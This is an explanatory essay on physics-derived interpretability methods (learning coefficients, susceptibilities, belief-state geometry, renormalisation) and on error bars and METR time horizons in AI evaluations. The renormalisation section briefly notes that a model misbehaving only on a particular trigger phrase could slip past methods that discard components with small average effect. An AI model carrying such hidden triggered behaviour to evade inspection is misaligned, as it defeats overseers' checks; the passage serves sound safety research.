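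In the same two-layer language model, the heads' curves started similar and then diverged. An automatic clustering of the curves matched a classification of the heads by what they do, such as attending to the previous token or taking part in induction. The coefficient is meant to measure complexity, and in the second layer, heads with low coefficients tended to run simple procedures like induction or bracket matching, while heads with high coefficients had memorised many common phrases.

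They also made a more specific prediction. The two induction heads had nearly the same coefficient at the end of training, but one had a clearly higher coefficient when measured on computer code. The group inferred that this head had specialised in patterns common in code, and tested this by disabling each head in turn. Disabling the supposed code head most harmed predictions involving punctuation and special characters, while the examples most affected by disabling the other head were less technical. A prediction like this is more convincing than a cluster that someone interprets afterwards, even though it concerns only two heads.

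The coefficients also led them to a circuit that nobody had described. Partway through training, some first-layer heads appeared to lose information about simple phrases, and the group suspected that these heads had begun to support heads in the second layer. They tested this hypothesis, which came from the geometry, with ordinary mechanistic interpretability. They used nested brackets, where a second-layer head has to match each closing bracket with the right opening one, and replaced only the signals that this head received from the suspected first-layer heads. This raised the loss, and the effect first appeared at about the point in training where the group had inferred a change of role from the coefficients.

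Wang and colleagues say they can't guarantee that any individual coefficient estimate in a transformer is accurate, but they have reason to believe the estimates are in the right order. If one head's estimate is higher than another's, its true coefficient is probably higher too.

### Spectroscopy

Much of Timaeus's later work measures responses instead of complexity. In physics, a magnet's susceptibility is how much its magnetisation changes in a weak magnetic field. Physicists can calculate it without applying the field, from how the magnetisation fluctuates on its own. Timaeus researchers use the same idea with the fluctuations their sampler produces.

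Gordon, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Spectroscopy*, imagine making one token slightly more common after a particular passage x in the training data. The response of a component C, such as an attention head, to a token y is

χ = −Cov[φ_C(w), ℓ_xy(w) − L(w)]

Here φ_C(w) is a quantity that depends on the component, ℓ_xy is the loss on that token, L is the average loss, and Cov, the covariance, measures how much two quantities rise and fall together as the sampler moves. Repeating this for every head gives each token, in its context, a list of numbers. The group's theory predicts that tokens that follow their contexts for similar reasons will have similar lists. In 2025 Baker and colleagues had tried the method on a three-million-parameter transformer, where it linked repeated text to the heads of the induction circuit.

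Gordon and colleagues applied it to Pythia-14M, a 14-million-parameter model from a family of open language models. They took 60,000 tokens in context from each of 13 kinds of text, 780,000 in all, and found 510 interpretable clusters. Some clusters separate different uses of the same symbol, such as a full stop inside a decimal and one at the end of a statement, or an asterisk for multiplication and one for emphasis. The clusters also remained coherent in larger Pythia models of up to 1.4 billion parameters.

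As a check, the group compared the clusters with the output of sparse autoencoders, additional networks that break a model's internal activity into many features. Half the clusters had a matching feature. The other half could be structure that sparse autoencoders miss, or they could be less meaningful than they appear. It would help to know how often clusters from a much cruder method, such as grouping tokens by the words around them, would also match a feature.

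The reverse procedure, patterning, may eventually provide a harder test. Timaeus (2026) describes it as using the measured responses to reweight the training data so that a model develops a chosen structure. *Patterning* (2026) uses the local learning coefficient as one of its targets because the coefficient determines which of two equally accurate algorithms a Bayesian learner prefers. If a researcher can choose the algorithm in advance and then get a model to learn it, the responses must contain some information about how the data shapes the model.

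### Who did which part

When Timaeus was announced, its research director was Daniel Murfet, a mathematician at the University of Melbourne and an expert in algebraic geometry, mathematical logic and singular learning theory. The executive director, Jesse Hoogland, had a master's degree in theoretical physics and had co-founded a health-technology company. Stan van Wingerden, who ran operations and now directs engineering, had the same degree and had been chief technology officer of an algorithmic trading firm. Their first funding was a grant of $142,000. According to MATS, Murfet left academia in early 2025 to direct the research. By 2026 the organisation had about 20 people and funding from the UK AI Security Institute, among others.

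Hoogland and colleagues' paper on stages records who did what, which is rare and useful evidence. Murfet had the original idea of dividing training into stages at the plateaus of the coefficient. Susan Wei, a statistician, advised on technical details, including the assumptions behind the estimates. Hoogland led the coding, experiments and analysis for the regression model, and George Wang did the same for the language model. Matthew Farrugia-Roberts led the writing of the final text and helped with coding and tuning.

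Murfet's contribution is the easiest to connect with his training as a mathematician. His idea comes from Watanabe's account of how a Bayesian learner moves between solutions, which depends on algebraic geometry. Without the geometry, there would be no general formula for λ and no reason to expect plateaus to mean anything. This meets the earlier test for transfer, because the argument fails without the borrowed mathematics. However, Murfet already worked on the theory, so he brought specific knowledge of it as well as general skill.

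Hoogland's documented contribution to the paper was mostly research engineering and analysis, and much of it required no physics. The methods use many concepts from physics, including free energy, temperature and susceptibilities, but there is no evidence that the staff with physics degrees introduced them. Watanabe's theory already used free energy, and Murfet had also done some work in mathematical physics.

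The step from theory to experiment depended on computational statistics. Lau and colleagues started with an integral that nobody could compute. They replaced the sharp boundary of the neighbourhood with a term that favours points near w*, and used a sampler that reads small batches of data rather than all of it. With each change, they gave up some rigour to make the calculation possible. Timaeus now calls sampling "the computational backbone of everything we do" and hires for it separately from pure theory. It also says that AI assistants already run experiments and write code for its researchers, so checking the assistants' work has become the main bottleneck.

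### Does the theory explain generalisation?

In *My criticism of singular learning theory*, Skalse (2023) argued that the theory doesn't explain why neural networks do well on new data. Its theorems show which parameter settings a Bayesian learner prefers, but not why those settings compute functions that suit the real world. That depends on how a network's design turns parameters into functions, and Skalse thought an explanation should start there.

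If a designer replaces w₁ with w₁³ in the bowl example, the model can represent exactly the same functions, but its loss becomes w₁⁶ + w₂². The first parameter now adds ⅙ to λ instead of ½, so Bayesian learning favours solutions with w₁ near zero more than before. A designer could use the same method to favour an absurd function, so a solution with a low coefficient is simple for that particular network but may not be sensible.

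Mathematicians who work on the theory largely accept that this part is unfinished. At the Sydney Mathematical Research Institute's *Focus Period, ‘Mathematical Science of AI Safety’*, which Murfet co-organised in late 2025, Simon Pepin Lehalleur said that a central open problem is how the geometry of the loss reflects the structure behind the data. Will Troiani presented one possible approach, which translates computer programs into geometric objects so that the form of an algorithm becomes part of the object's shape. The idea that anything similar holds for large networks is still a hypothesis.

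To measure with the coefficient, Timaeus's researchers only need it to change when a model's internal structure changes, and they can check that without knowing why networks generalise. Skalse's criticism therefore weakens the theory's explanation of generalisation much more than it weakens the case for measuring with the coefficient.

### From Bayesian learning to gradient descent

Watanabe's theorems describe a Bayesian learner, which assigns a probability to every parameter setting and updates those probabilities as the amount of data grows. They don't cover ordinary training, which follows a single path through the settings as the number of steps grows. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026), which extends the theory to models that learn from rewards, calls the theory's connection to stages in ordinary training conjectural.

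Researchers mostly reply by treating Bayesian learning as a toy model of training. *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* (2025) describes deriving predictions from this idealised process and then testing them on networks trained in the usual way. Chen and colleagues did something similar in 2023 with small autoencoders, networks that compress their input and rebuild it. Under both Bayesian learning and ordinary training, the autoencoders switched suddenly between ways of encoding the data, and the estimated learning coefficient changed at the same time.

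There is some progress on the theory too. *Langevin dynamics along the zero set of real-analytic potentials* (2026) shows that gradient descent with added noise tends to move from less singular regions to more singular ones, which could help explain why it finds solutions that generalise. But the result requires a very smooth loss and doesn't cover neurons that output either their summed input or zero, which are common in practice. In another abstract for the Sydney programme, the mathematician Rohan Hitchcock asks why samplers seem to measure the geometry of very large networks at all, which he calls poorly understood and in several respects surprising.

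When Timaeus launched, it said the strongest critique it knew of was that, although sudden transitions do occur in training, nobody knew how common they were or whether they were a good target for alignment research. If most important structures form gradually, looking for plateaus in a curve will miss them. Hoogland and colleagues expect this method to reveal only large-scale changes. Spectroscopy avoids part of the problem because it can examine a single finished model.

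### Whether simpler tools would do

Most of the evidence for these methods comes from the people who developed them. *Susceptibilities for Neural Networks Learning from Physical Data* (2026), for example, cites experiments in support of the approach, many of them by Timaeus staff and their collaborators. An outside test is therefore especially valuable.

In *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*, Ji, Wang and Sun (2026), at the University of California, Los Angeles, also studied bracket matching, using the billion-parameter model Pythia-1B. They first identified the circuit by intervening on the model, without using geometry. Then they measured the geometry around each of the model's 144 components (128 attention heads and 16 blocks of neurons) at all 154 saved points in training. If the two approaches describe the same computation,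 components should become more tightly constrained as they start to matter more.

With the usual settings, the standard sampler moved each weight by several times the weight's own size and changed the model's predictions, so it was no longer exploring the neighbourhood of the trained model. When the group strengthened the pull towards the trained weights enough to preserve the predictions, the pull determined the result and the data hardly mattered. They had to define the permitted region explicitly instead. This casts doubt on applying the same method to large models, though it doesn't refute the earlier results on much smaller ones.

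They also compared the coefficient with Fisher information, a standard statistical measure of how quickly a model's predictions change as its parameters move. Changes in a component's total Fisher information followed changes in its importance to the task, with a median rank correlation of 0.51. Much of that correlation reflected a trend shared across the whole model, so it is weaker evidence about individual components than it appears. A count of tightly constrained directions, which is conceptually closer to λ, did carry information specific to each component, but it didn't track the growth of components already in the circuit. The standard sampler detected more than curvature only because it strayed too far from the model's parameters.

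These findings need not conflict with Hoogland and colleagues' control, in which curvature missed three of four boundaries, because the two groups measured curvature differently. Hoogland's group used only the trace and the largest eigenvalues for a whole model. Ji and colleagues measured the full range of curvatures in each component, which is a much stronger alternative to the coefficient. Nobody appears to have tried this fuller measurement on the small regression model where the coefficient did best. If it found the same stages there, researchers would have used Watanabe's geometry to decide where to look, but they could have made the discovery with ordinary statistics.

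## Computational mechanics and renormalisation in interpretability

Computational mechanics, a branch of physics that studies how well an observer can predict a random process, needed much less adapting than Watanabe's theory, which Timaeus could use for measurement only with a sampler and several approximations. In 2024 a small group used computational mechanics to calculate a shape that should appear inside a trained transformer, and then found it. Renormalisation, the method physicists use to work out which details of a system still matter at larger scales, has a far longer record of success in physics, but its use in interpretability is still mostly a research programme.

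### Belief states

In a Markov process, the next step depends only on the current state. In a hidden Markov process, an observer sees only the tokens that the process emits and has to infer the state from them.

Suppose someone is flipping a coin that is either fair or lands heads 90% of the time, and an observer thinks the two equally likely. If the first flip is heads, Bayes' rule gives a probability of 0.45/(0.45 + 0.25), or 0.64, that the coin is biased. Now suppose the person has a 10% chance of switching to the other coin after each flip. The next coin is biased if the person kept a biased coin or switched from a fair one, which has probability 0.64 × 0.9 + 0.36 × 0.1, or 0.61.

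The observer's list of probabilities, here (0.61, 0.39), is a belief state. Write η for the old belief and T^(x) for a table with the probabilities of emitting token x while moving from each state to each other state. The new belief is

η′ = ηT^(x) / (ηT^(x)**1**)

where **1** is a column of ones, which adds up the entries. For a head, the rows of the table are (0.81, 0.09) for the biased coin and (0.05, 0.45) for the fair one. Starting from (0.5, 0.5), the top of the fraction is (0.43, 0.27) and the bottom is 0.70, which gives (0.61, 0.39) again.

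The observer assigns the biased coin a probability of 0.29 after a head followed by a tail, but 0.38 after a tail followed by a head. The order matters because the person may have switched coins since the earlier flip, so the observer can't just count heads. The observer can still forget the flips themselves, since the belief state contains all the information they provide about future flips.

Statisticians call this calculation Bayesian filtering, and it isn't specific to physics. *Adam Shai and Paul Riechers on Computational Mechanics* (Filan, 2024) introduces computational mechanics as a sub-field of physics. The field adds the study of all the beliefs an observer can reach. With three hidden states, each belief is a point in a triangle whose corners represent certainty. In the simplest interesting cases, each token maps the whole triangle to a smaller, distorted copy inside it. If there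 are three tokens, the set of reachable beliefs is a fractal made of three shrunken copies of itself, each made of three smaller copies, and so on. An observer may therefore need infinitely many belief states to predict a process with only three hidden states.

### A predicted fractal

In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) trained a small transformer on Mess3, a process that has three hidden states and emits the letters A, B and C. The training data consisted only of strings of these letters. The researchers calculated the fractal from the generator and then looked for it in the residual stream, the list of numbers that a transformer keeps for each token and every layer adds to.

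They used a linear probe, a simple formula that estimates a quantity from a network's internal numbers. For every possible input, they recorded the vector a of 64 numbers at the end of the network and calculated the correct belief b. They then chose a matrix W and a vector c so that Wa + c was as close to b as possible on average. When plotted, the values of Wa + c closely resembled the predicted fractal.

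A probe with 64 inputs is flexible enough that it could have produced a fractal simply because the group fitted it to one. To test this, they fitted the probe on 20% of the model's inputs, and the fractal still appeared on the other 80%. They also shuffled the beliefs among the inputs, which kept the target shape but broke its connection with the text, and the probe's outputs then all fell in the middle of the triangle. The fractal emerged gradually during training, and the probe's error fell as the model's predictions improved.

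Mess3 is a fairly easy test, though, because each belief implies different probabilities for the next letter. A model that predicts the next letter well has to carry most of that information to its last layer anyway. The group's second process, a harder test, emits two random bits, then a third that is 0 if they match and 1 if they differ, and repeats. An observer who joins partway has to work out where the cycle begins. This process has 36 belief states, many of which give the same odds for the next bit. Distances between the model's representations closely followed distances between beliefs (R² of 0.95, where 1 is a perfect match) and followed differences in next-bit odds much less closely (R² of 0.31), so the model was keeping information that it would need only later.

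For this process, the probe failed on each layer individually and worked only when the group combined the activations from all layers. The theory implies that the information should be somewhere in the network, but it doesn't determine where or require a linear layout. At a hackathon, one participant built a transformer by hand that solves the task perfectly without a linear layout. So the theory predicted the geometry, and the experiments showed that ordinary training produces it in a form that a linear probe can read.

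These processes had only three to five hidden states and two or three tokens. Shai and colleagues also didn't test whether the model updates its beliefs by Bayes' rule or arrives at them in some other way.

*Structure and Scale in Simplicial Sequence Modelling* (Farrugia-Roberts, 2026) repeated the Mess3 experiment with longer training. In 16 transformers trained for ten times as long as the original, the probe's error kept falling, roughly as a power law. In a single transformer trained for a hundred times as long, the error eventually rose again and seemed to level off. A finite transformer can't compute the exact Bayesian beliefs, so it may settle on something close to them. One run is weak evidence, but it suggests that the predicted geometry is a very good approximation to what these models learn, though perhaps not an exact description.

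Some of the group already knew the physics behind this experiment. Mess3 comes from a 2017 paper by Sarah Marzen, one of the 2024 group, and the physicist James Crutchfield. Paul Riechers, another member, had also published with Crutchfield on the mathematics of belief updating. Shai, by contrast, describes himself as a neuroscientist turned interpretability researcher. It took knowledge of computational mechanics to pick a process whose beliefs form such an unlikely shape, which made the test more convincing, though anyone who knew Bayesian filtering could have probed a transformer for beliefs.

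### What Simplex did next

Shai and Riechers founded Simplex to continue this work. *Understanding intelligence* (Mahalingam, 2025) describes it as a research organisation funded by the Astera Institute.

One puzzle was how a transformer could compute beliefs. Bayesian updating goes one token at a time, with each step needing the result of the last, whereas attention heads look at all the earlier tokens in parallel. In *Constrained Belief Updating and Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations*, Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues worked out what a model could do under the restrictions of attention, which is essentially to add up separate contributions from earlier tokens.

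The coin example shows how well this can work. The 10% chance of a switch brings every belief a fifth of the way back towards even odds, so the evidence from a flip fades by a factor of 0.8 at each step. Before it fades, a head on its own moves the belief up by 0.14 and a tail moves it down by 0.33. Adding up the faded contributions gives a fair approximation, except after two tails:

| Flips | Exact belief that the coin is biased | Sum of faded contributions |
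|---|---|---|
| Head, head | 0.69 | 0.71 |
| Head, tail | 0.29 | 0.32 |
| Tail, head | 0.38 | 0.40 |
| Tail, tail | 0.15 | 0.02 |

The factor 0.8 is an eigenvalue of the table of switching probabilities. The group similarly used the eigenvalues of Mess3 to predict how attention should fall off with distance and how the fractal should be distorted after the first attention layer. According to Simplex, the measured activations matched this distorted fractal well, though not perfectly, even without a fitted probe. This is better evidence than the original fractal in one respect, because the theory predicted a specific error at a specific place in the network.

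Simplex also tested the theory on sequences of flips, each from one of 29 coins whose chances of heads were evenly spaced from 1/30 to 29/30. When the coin is fair, a good predictor's expected loss should rise at first and fall again only after more flips. The predictor starts by giving heads the correct probability, 0.5, but raises it to 0.66 after one head, which increases its expected loss on the next flip from 1 bit to about 1.07. The trained models showed this temporary rise, which would have been easy to mistake for a flaw in training.

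Another project corrected the original theory, which had assumed that beliefs are ordinary probabilities over mutually exclusive states. Describing some processes this way would take infinitely many states, but only a few dimensions are needed if the states can overlap, as quantum states can. Simplex found that networks trained on such processes learned this low-dimensional geometry. Their representations needn't fit inside a triangle or its higher-dimensional equivalents, though the networks themselves are ordinary software and not physically quantum.

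The work on separate factors matters more for large models because it addresses how many dimensions a belief takes up. In *Transformers learn factored representations*, Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026) combined the outputs of five independent processes into a single token from a vocabulary of 432, with nothing in the data to indicate that there were five parts. Each process has a three-dimensional hidden state, so a joint belief about all of them needs 3⁵ − 1 = 242 dimensions, while five separate beliefs need only 5 × 2 = 10. After training, about ten dimensions accounted for 95% of the variation in the model's activations, whereas the joint belief would have needed 135. Larger models, with room for all 242 dimensions, gave similar results. When the group made the processes slightly dependent, so that separate beliefs lost some information, models still learned the separate form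 first and added dimensions later.

Ehrlich, Baltieri and colleagues (2026), in *Beliefs in feedback*, extended this to agents that respond to each other. They proved that an observer who sees every action can still keep a separate belief about each agent. With two agents, three hidden states each and three possible actions, separate beliefs take 10 dimensions, compared with 26 for a joint belief. They also changed a trained model's belief about one agent by copying in the belief from a different sequence. The model's predictions moved about 98% of the way to what a Bayesian observer with the new belief would predict, though the intervention didn't work well on every process they tried. A probe alone can't show that a model uses the information the probe reads, so the intervention adds evidence that the earlier work lacked.

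Real text comes from many sources, and a reader has to infer which one. In *the geometry of nonergodic composition*, Ray, Riechers and Shai imitate this by drawing each sequence from one of two versions of Mess3. The theory predicts two cones, each widening as the evidence for its source grows. A linear probe recovered the beliefs from a trained transformer with an R² of about 0.985. The same method gave about 0.45 on an untrained network, so a moderate score means little without that comparison. The beliefs vary in five dimensions and the next-token odds in only two, which makes this a harder test than the original fractal. The geometry was clearest when training started from small weights.

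### The search in a large language model

Researchers wrote the generator in all of these experiments, so they could calculate the correct beliefs. They can't do this for English, because nobody knows the hidden states behind it. Shai and colleagues also expected that the beliefs needed for natural language would have more dimensions than the residual stream, so a large model would have to store them in compressed form.

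In *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), Levinson, an independent researcher supported by Simplex, searched for such structures in Gemma-2-9B, a nine-billion-parameter language model. Levinson took 16,384 features that a sparse autoencoder had found at one layer, grouped those that point in related directions, and fitted a triangle or a similar shape with more corners to each group. Thirteen groups looked promising. Three groups of random features, screened the same way for comparison, also passed.

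If the model blends several hidden possibilities, a position inside the triangle should predict the next token better than any single feature does. Five of the 13 real groups passed this test on at least one of two sets of samples, and none of the three random groups did. In one group, the corners seemed to correspond to the first, second and third person, and pushing the model towards a corner tended to change its text to match. This group's score on the pushing test, 0.42, was the highest of any group, but the random groups scored as high as 0.36.

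Levinson calls the evidence preliminary, and it is weaker than it looks from the fact that only real groups passed. If the five passes had been distributed at random among the 16 groups, all five would have landed on real groups about 29% of the time. The test is also lenient because it compares a position in a triangle, which consists of two numbers, with a single feature as a predictor. A group that contained two useful features might therefore pass without representing a belief. The group with the most consistent predictions had no clear meaning, which fits that explanation. The evidence for belief geometry in large language models is therefore limited to a few candidates in one layer of one model.

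### Coarse-graining a chain of magnets

Renormalisation starts from the observation that a system can look simpler from further away. The standard first example is the Ising chain, which is the Ising model with its magnets in a single row. Each magnet has the value +1 if it points up and −1 if it points down. The coupling K measures how strongly neighbouring magnets tend to align, relative to the random disturbance from heat. The probability of an arrangement is proportional to e^(KS), where S is found by multiplying the values of each neighbouring pair and adding up the results.

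To coarse-grain the chain, remove every second magnet and ask what coupling would make the remaining ones behave as they did before. Take three magnets in a row and add up the weights for both positions of the middle one. If the outer two agree, the total is e^(2K) + e^(−2K). If they disagree, it is 2. The outer magnets therefore still prefer to agree, as though they had a direct coupling K′ that satisfies

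e^(2K′) = (e^(2K) + e^(−2K)) / 2

When K is 1.0, the right-hand side is 3.76 and K′ is 0.66. The same step applied again and again gives:

| Rounds of removal | Coupling | Average product of neighbours |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.76 |
| 1 | 0.66 | 0.58 |
| 2 | 0.35 | 0.34 |
| 3 | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| 4 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

This loses no information about the magnets that remain. In the original chain, magnets two places apart had an average product of 0.58, and after one round they are neighbours with the same average. After four rounds, neighbours are magnets that began 16 places apart, and they are nearly independent. Tracking the coupling alone is enough to show that the chain can't stay magnetised at any temperature above absolute zero, because the coupling shrinks towards zero from any finite starting value.

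Physicists call a quantity relevant if it grows under repeated coarse-graining and irrelevant if it shrinks. In many materials, most microscopic details are irrelevant, so quite different materials behave alike at large scales. This is called universality, and it explains much of the appeal of renormalisation to researchers trying to understand models with billions of parameters.

### A programme for networks

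Greenspan, Berman and colleagues (2026) set out a research agenda based on this idea in *Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability*. Greenspan, who also wrote *Is AI Physical?*, and several of her co-authors, including Brill, work at Principles of Intelligence (formerly PIBBSS). The goal is to build interpretability tools that simplify a network and also bound what the simplification could have missed. Ideally, a researcher could prove that no change confined to the discarded details can alter a chosen behaviour by more than a stated amount, a kind of guarantee that existing tools don't offer.

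The agenda distinguishes renormalisation that networks do on their own from renormalisation that researchers apply after training. A diffusion model, which makes images by gradually removing noise, tends to settle the overall composition before the textures. Greenspan and colleagues call this coarse-to-fine process implicit renormalisation. In explicit renormalisation, a researcher simplifies a trained network at a chosen level of detail. Sparse autoencoders do something similar by accident. A small one may have a single feature for scientists in general, while a larger one may have separate features for Einstein and Turing. Nobody knows whether the network itself uses either level of detail.

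Sparse autoencoders grew out of a hypothesis about how networks store features, which researchers first confirmed in a toy model. The group plans to follow the same path, starting with a toy model of renormalisation. Researchers would train networks on artificial data with a known hierarchy, look for that hierarchy inside the networks, and try to prove a limit on the influence of fine details. Brill has already released code that generates such data from his percolation model. The second goal is a general tool that extracts structure from real models at an adjustable level of detail.

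The proposed check is to disturb only the parts of the network that the method labels irrelevant and measure whether the chosen behaviour changes by more than the stated tolerance. If it does, the method has failed on that network.

All of this is still a proposal, as the paper reports no experiment of its own and leaves both the toy model and the tool for future work. The established results it draws on mostly concern idealised cases, such as infinitely wide networks. In those networks, a measure of similarity between inputs, called a kernel, fully determines the network's behaviour and gives a natural way to rank features by importance. Physicists have drawn parallels between renormalisation and deep learning since at least 2014, when Mehta and Schwab claimed an exact mapping between the two, so a lack of time doesn't explain why there is no working tool.

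### What a network may lack

Coarse-graining works so well on the chain because the chain has several convenient properties, and a network may have none of them. The most obvious is locality. Each magnet interacts only with its two neighbours, so removing one creates a single new link. Even on a two-dimensional grid, removing alternate magnets creates couplings between distant ones, and dropping those couplings to keep the description simple makes it inexact, as Greenspan and colleagues acknowledge. In a transformer, attention can connect a token to any earlier token, and there is no obvious sense in which two neurons are near each other.

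Symmetry also makes the chain easier to coarse-grain. All the links have the same strength, so one coupling describes them all. If every link were different, the same calculation would still work, but the physicist would have to track a separate number for each. Flipping every magnet also leaves the chain's behaviour unchanged, which guarantees that coarse-graining won't introduce a preference for up or down. The weights of a trained network are nearly all different, and few such symmetries limit what a coarser description might have to include.

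The guarantee depends on separation of scales, meaning that small details can vary without changing the large-scale behaviour. Suppose a method discards 10,000 components, each of which can shift some output by at most 0.001. If their effects are independent, they will typically add up to about 0.1, but if they all push the same way, the total can reach 10. Locality often prevents such coordinated effects in physics, but training or an attacker could produce them in a network.

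Safety researchers worry most about rare behaviour, which makes this harder. If a model misbehaves only when its input contains a particular phrase, the components responsible would hardly affect its average performance, so a method that ranks components by average effect would discard them first. The group discusses a related problem from physics, the dangerously irrelevant quantity, which shrinks under coarse-graining but still changes the large-scale behaviour. They conclude that researchers must choose carefully which behaviours to preserve, which is sensible but works best for dangers somebody has already thought of.

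A coarser description isn't always simpler. When Ehrlich and colleagues coarse-grained the behaviour of interacting agents, the agents' separate beliefs could merge into one that needed more dimensions.

Greenspan and colleagues reply that they expect a rich analogy with physics and don't claim that networks are strictly renormalisable. Distance could mean separation in a text or similarity under a kernel. In physics, quite different ways of coarse-graining often lead to the same large-scale theory, so researchers may not have to find the correct scale. They also think that a guarantee that holds only weakly would be valuable, and that a failed scheme would reveal something about the network.

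This is a good reason to try, but it also makes the programme hard to refute. If a scheme fails, its designers may have chosen the wrong scale, cut-off or measure of relevance, all of which the group lists as possible causes. Each failure would therefore count against one scheme, not the general idea. The programme would be easier to judge if its supporters named in advance a toy network on which a particular scheme has to succeed.

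### Why one theory reached a test sooner

Computational mechanics is a theory of predicting sequences, which is what language models are trained to do. Shai's group could treat tokens as the theory's observations and had to adapt very little else. Renormalisation is a theory of systems spread out in space, so a researcher applying it to a network first has to decide what will stand in for distance, coupling and scale. If the experiment fails, one of those decisions may be the cause.

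Mess3's small size also helped, because the group could calculate the whole answer beforehand. If they had then found a blob in the residual stream, readers would have known that the prediction was wrong. The Ising chain can also be solved exactly, but it models magnets. Renormalisation still lacks a comparable model for networks, so the agenda is right to put its toy model first.

Computational mechanics loses much of this advantage on natural text. If infinitely many states are allowed, every sequence has some hidden Markov process that can generate it, so the claim that a language model tracks beliefs about the hidden state of some process can hardly be wrong. The claim becomes testable only when someone specifies the process. Levinson had to choose how to group the features, which shapes to fit and what would count as a pass. Similar choices make renormalisation hard to test. An intermediate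 step would be to put a long string from Mess3 into a large language model's prompt and look for the fractal in the model's activations, since the right beliefs would again be known in advance.

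## Measurement and error in AI evaluations

Shai's group had calculated the right answer before they looked inside a model, which evaluators can almost never do. Evaluators want to know what a model can do in general, but they can only test it on particular tasks. Statistical training helps them estimate how much a score might have differed on another set of similar tasks. It helps much less with judging whether the tasks measure the right thing or whether the model solved them legitimately.

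### Error bars

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, drew on statistical theory and the literature on designing experiments to show researchers how to analyse language models' test results. The basic tool is the standard error, which is roughly how far a score would typically land from the model's true average if someone drew a fresh set of questions. For n independent questions, of which the model answers a fraction p correctly,

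SE = √(p(1 − p) / n)

A score of 80% on 200 independent questions has a standard error of 2.8 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors either way, from 74% to 86%.

Test questions often aren't independent. Ten questions may refer to the same passage, and a model that misreads the passage will get several wrong together. If questions come in groups of m, and results within a group have correlation ρ, the standard error grows by a factor of √(1 + (m − 1)ρ). With groups of ten and a correlation of 0.3, that factor is 1.92, so the standard error rises to 5.4 points and the interval widens to between 69% and 91%. The 200 questions give about as much precision as 54 independent ones.

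Running the same questions again doesn't fix this. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, when GPT-5 attempted tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third of them, failed every time on another third and had mixed results on the rest. Suppose a model either always passed or always failed each of 200 tasks. Eight runs of each would produce 1,600 results, and an analyst who treated them as independent would report a standard error of 1.0 point when the right figure was still 2.8.

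Comparing two models on the same questions is easier than measuring either one. Suppose a second model scores 86% on the same 200 independent questions, getting 20 right that the first model missed and missing 8 that the first got right. An analyst who treats the two scores as unrelated will calculate a standard error of 3.7 points for the six-point gap, so the gap could easily be luck. But the models tended to miss the same questions, and subtracting their results question by question removes that shared variation. The standard error falls to 2.6 points, less than half the gap.

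*Don't Pass@k* (2025) recommends declaring a difference only when the two models' intervals don't overlap. That rule is too strict for this example, where the intervals of 74–86% and 81–91% overlap. The paper's Bayesian method is more useful for small samples. If a model passes ten tasks out of ten, the formula above gives a standard error of zero, even though the true success rate is still uncertain. A Bayesian who initially thought every success rate equally likely would conclude that the true rate probably lies between 72% and 99.8%.

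Many evaluators now use another language model to grade answers. If this judge consistently scores answers too high, adding more questions won't reduce the error. One remedy is to have people grade a random subset and correct for the average disagreement. For example, if the judge gives 2,000 answers an average of 70%, and people regrade a random 100 of them six points lower on average, the corrected score is 64%. The interval around that score also has to include the uncertainty from estimating the six-point difference on only 100 answers. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) provides software for such corrections. According to the paper, the status quo is still to run statistics on raw judge scores or to report no uncertainty at all. Its developers hadn't tested whether people who see a correct interval use it when making decisions.

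### How METR calculates a time horizon

METR's time horizon is probably the best-known measurement in AI evaluation. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a human, that the model completes with a 50% success rate. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, wanted a scale that could cover both very weak and very strong models, because most benchmarks soon become too easy to distinguish the best models.

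"Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks" uses 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The easiest take a few seconds, such as picking out the shell script from a list of four file names. One of the eight-hour tasks is to make a program for testing trading strategies run 30 times faster. Professionals with about five years' experience on average made more than 800 timed attempts, totaling 2,529 hours. Each task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times, so if one person takes an hour and another takes four, it counts as a two-hour task. Researchers estimated the lengths of the 21 tasks that had no usable times.

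Each model then attempted each task about eight times, and the group fitted a curve to its successes and failures:

p = σ(β(log h − log t)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ)

Here p is the chance of success on a task of length t, h is the time horizon, and β determines how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the bracket is zero and p is one half. With a horizon of two hours and β of 0.86, the model should succeed on 80% of 24-minute tasks and 23% of eight-hour tasks. The 80% horizon would be a fifth of the 50% horizon, which is about the ratio Kwa and colleagues found.

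The confidence interval comes from a bootstrap, which imitates collecting the data again by resampling the data already in hand. The program draws task families at random, with replacement, so some families appear more than once and others not at all. It then does the same for the tasks in each family and the runs of each task, refits the curve, and repeats all of this 10,000 times. The middle 95% of the resulting horizons form the interval. Drawing whole families first accounts for the tendency of tasks in a family to be easy or hard together.

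Kwa and colleagues estimated the doubling time by fitting a straight line to the logarithm of the horizon against release date. For models released between 2019 and early 2025, it was 207 days, with an interval of 166 to 240. As a rough check, the horizon rose from two seconds for GPT-2 to 110 minutes for o3, released about six years later. That is nearly 12 doublings, or about one every six months. They trust the trend more than any single point on it, because an unusually easy set of tasks would raise every model's horizon together and barely change the slope.

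The same reasoning partly answers Witkin's complaint in *Against the METR graph* that METR relied on a very small and biased sample of human testers. If every human time were twice as long as it should be, every horizon would also be twice as long, and the doubling time wouldn't change. A bias that varied with task length would be more serious because it could change the doubling time, just as errors at one end of the range tilted the whole line for scaling laws.

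### Running out of long tasks

To find where a model's success rate falls to one half, researchers need tasks that it fails, and METR was running short of them. In a comment on *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor*, a member of Kwa's group said they had made roughly the minimum number of tasks needed for acceptable error bars. *How to game the METR plot* pointed out that the best models of 2025 had horizons between one and four hours, a range with only 14 tasks.

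In January 2026, METR (2026) enlarged the suite to 228 tasks and more than doubled the number that take eight hours or longer, from 14 to 31. The larger suite lowered the upper end of the interval for Claude Opus 4.5 from 4.4 times the estimate to 2.3 times. But METR had measured human times for only five of the 31 long tasks and estimated the rest.

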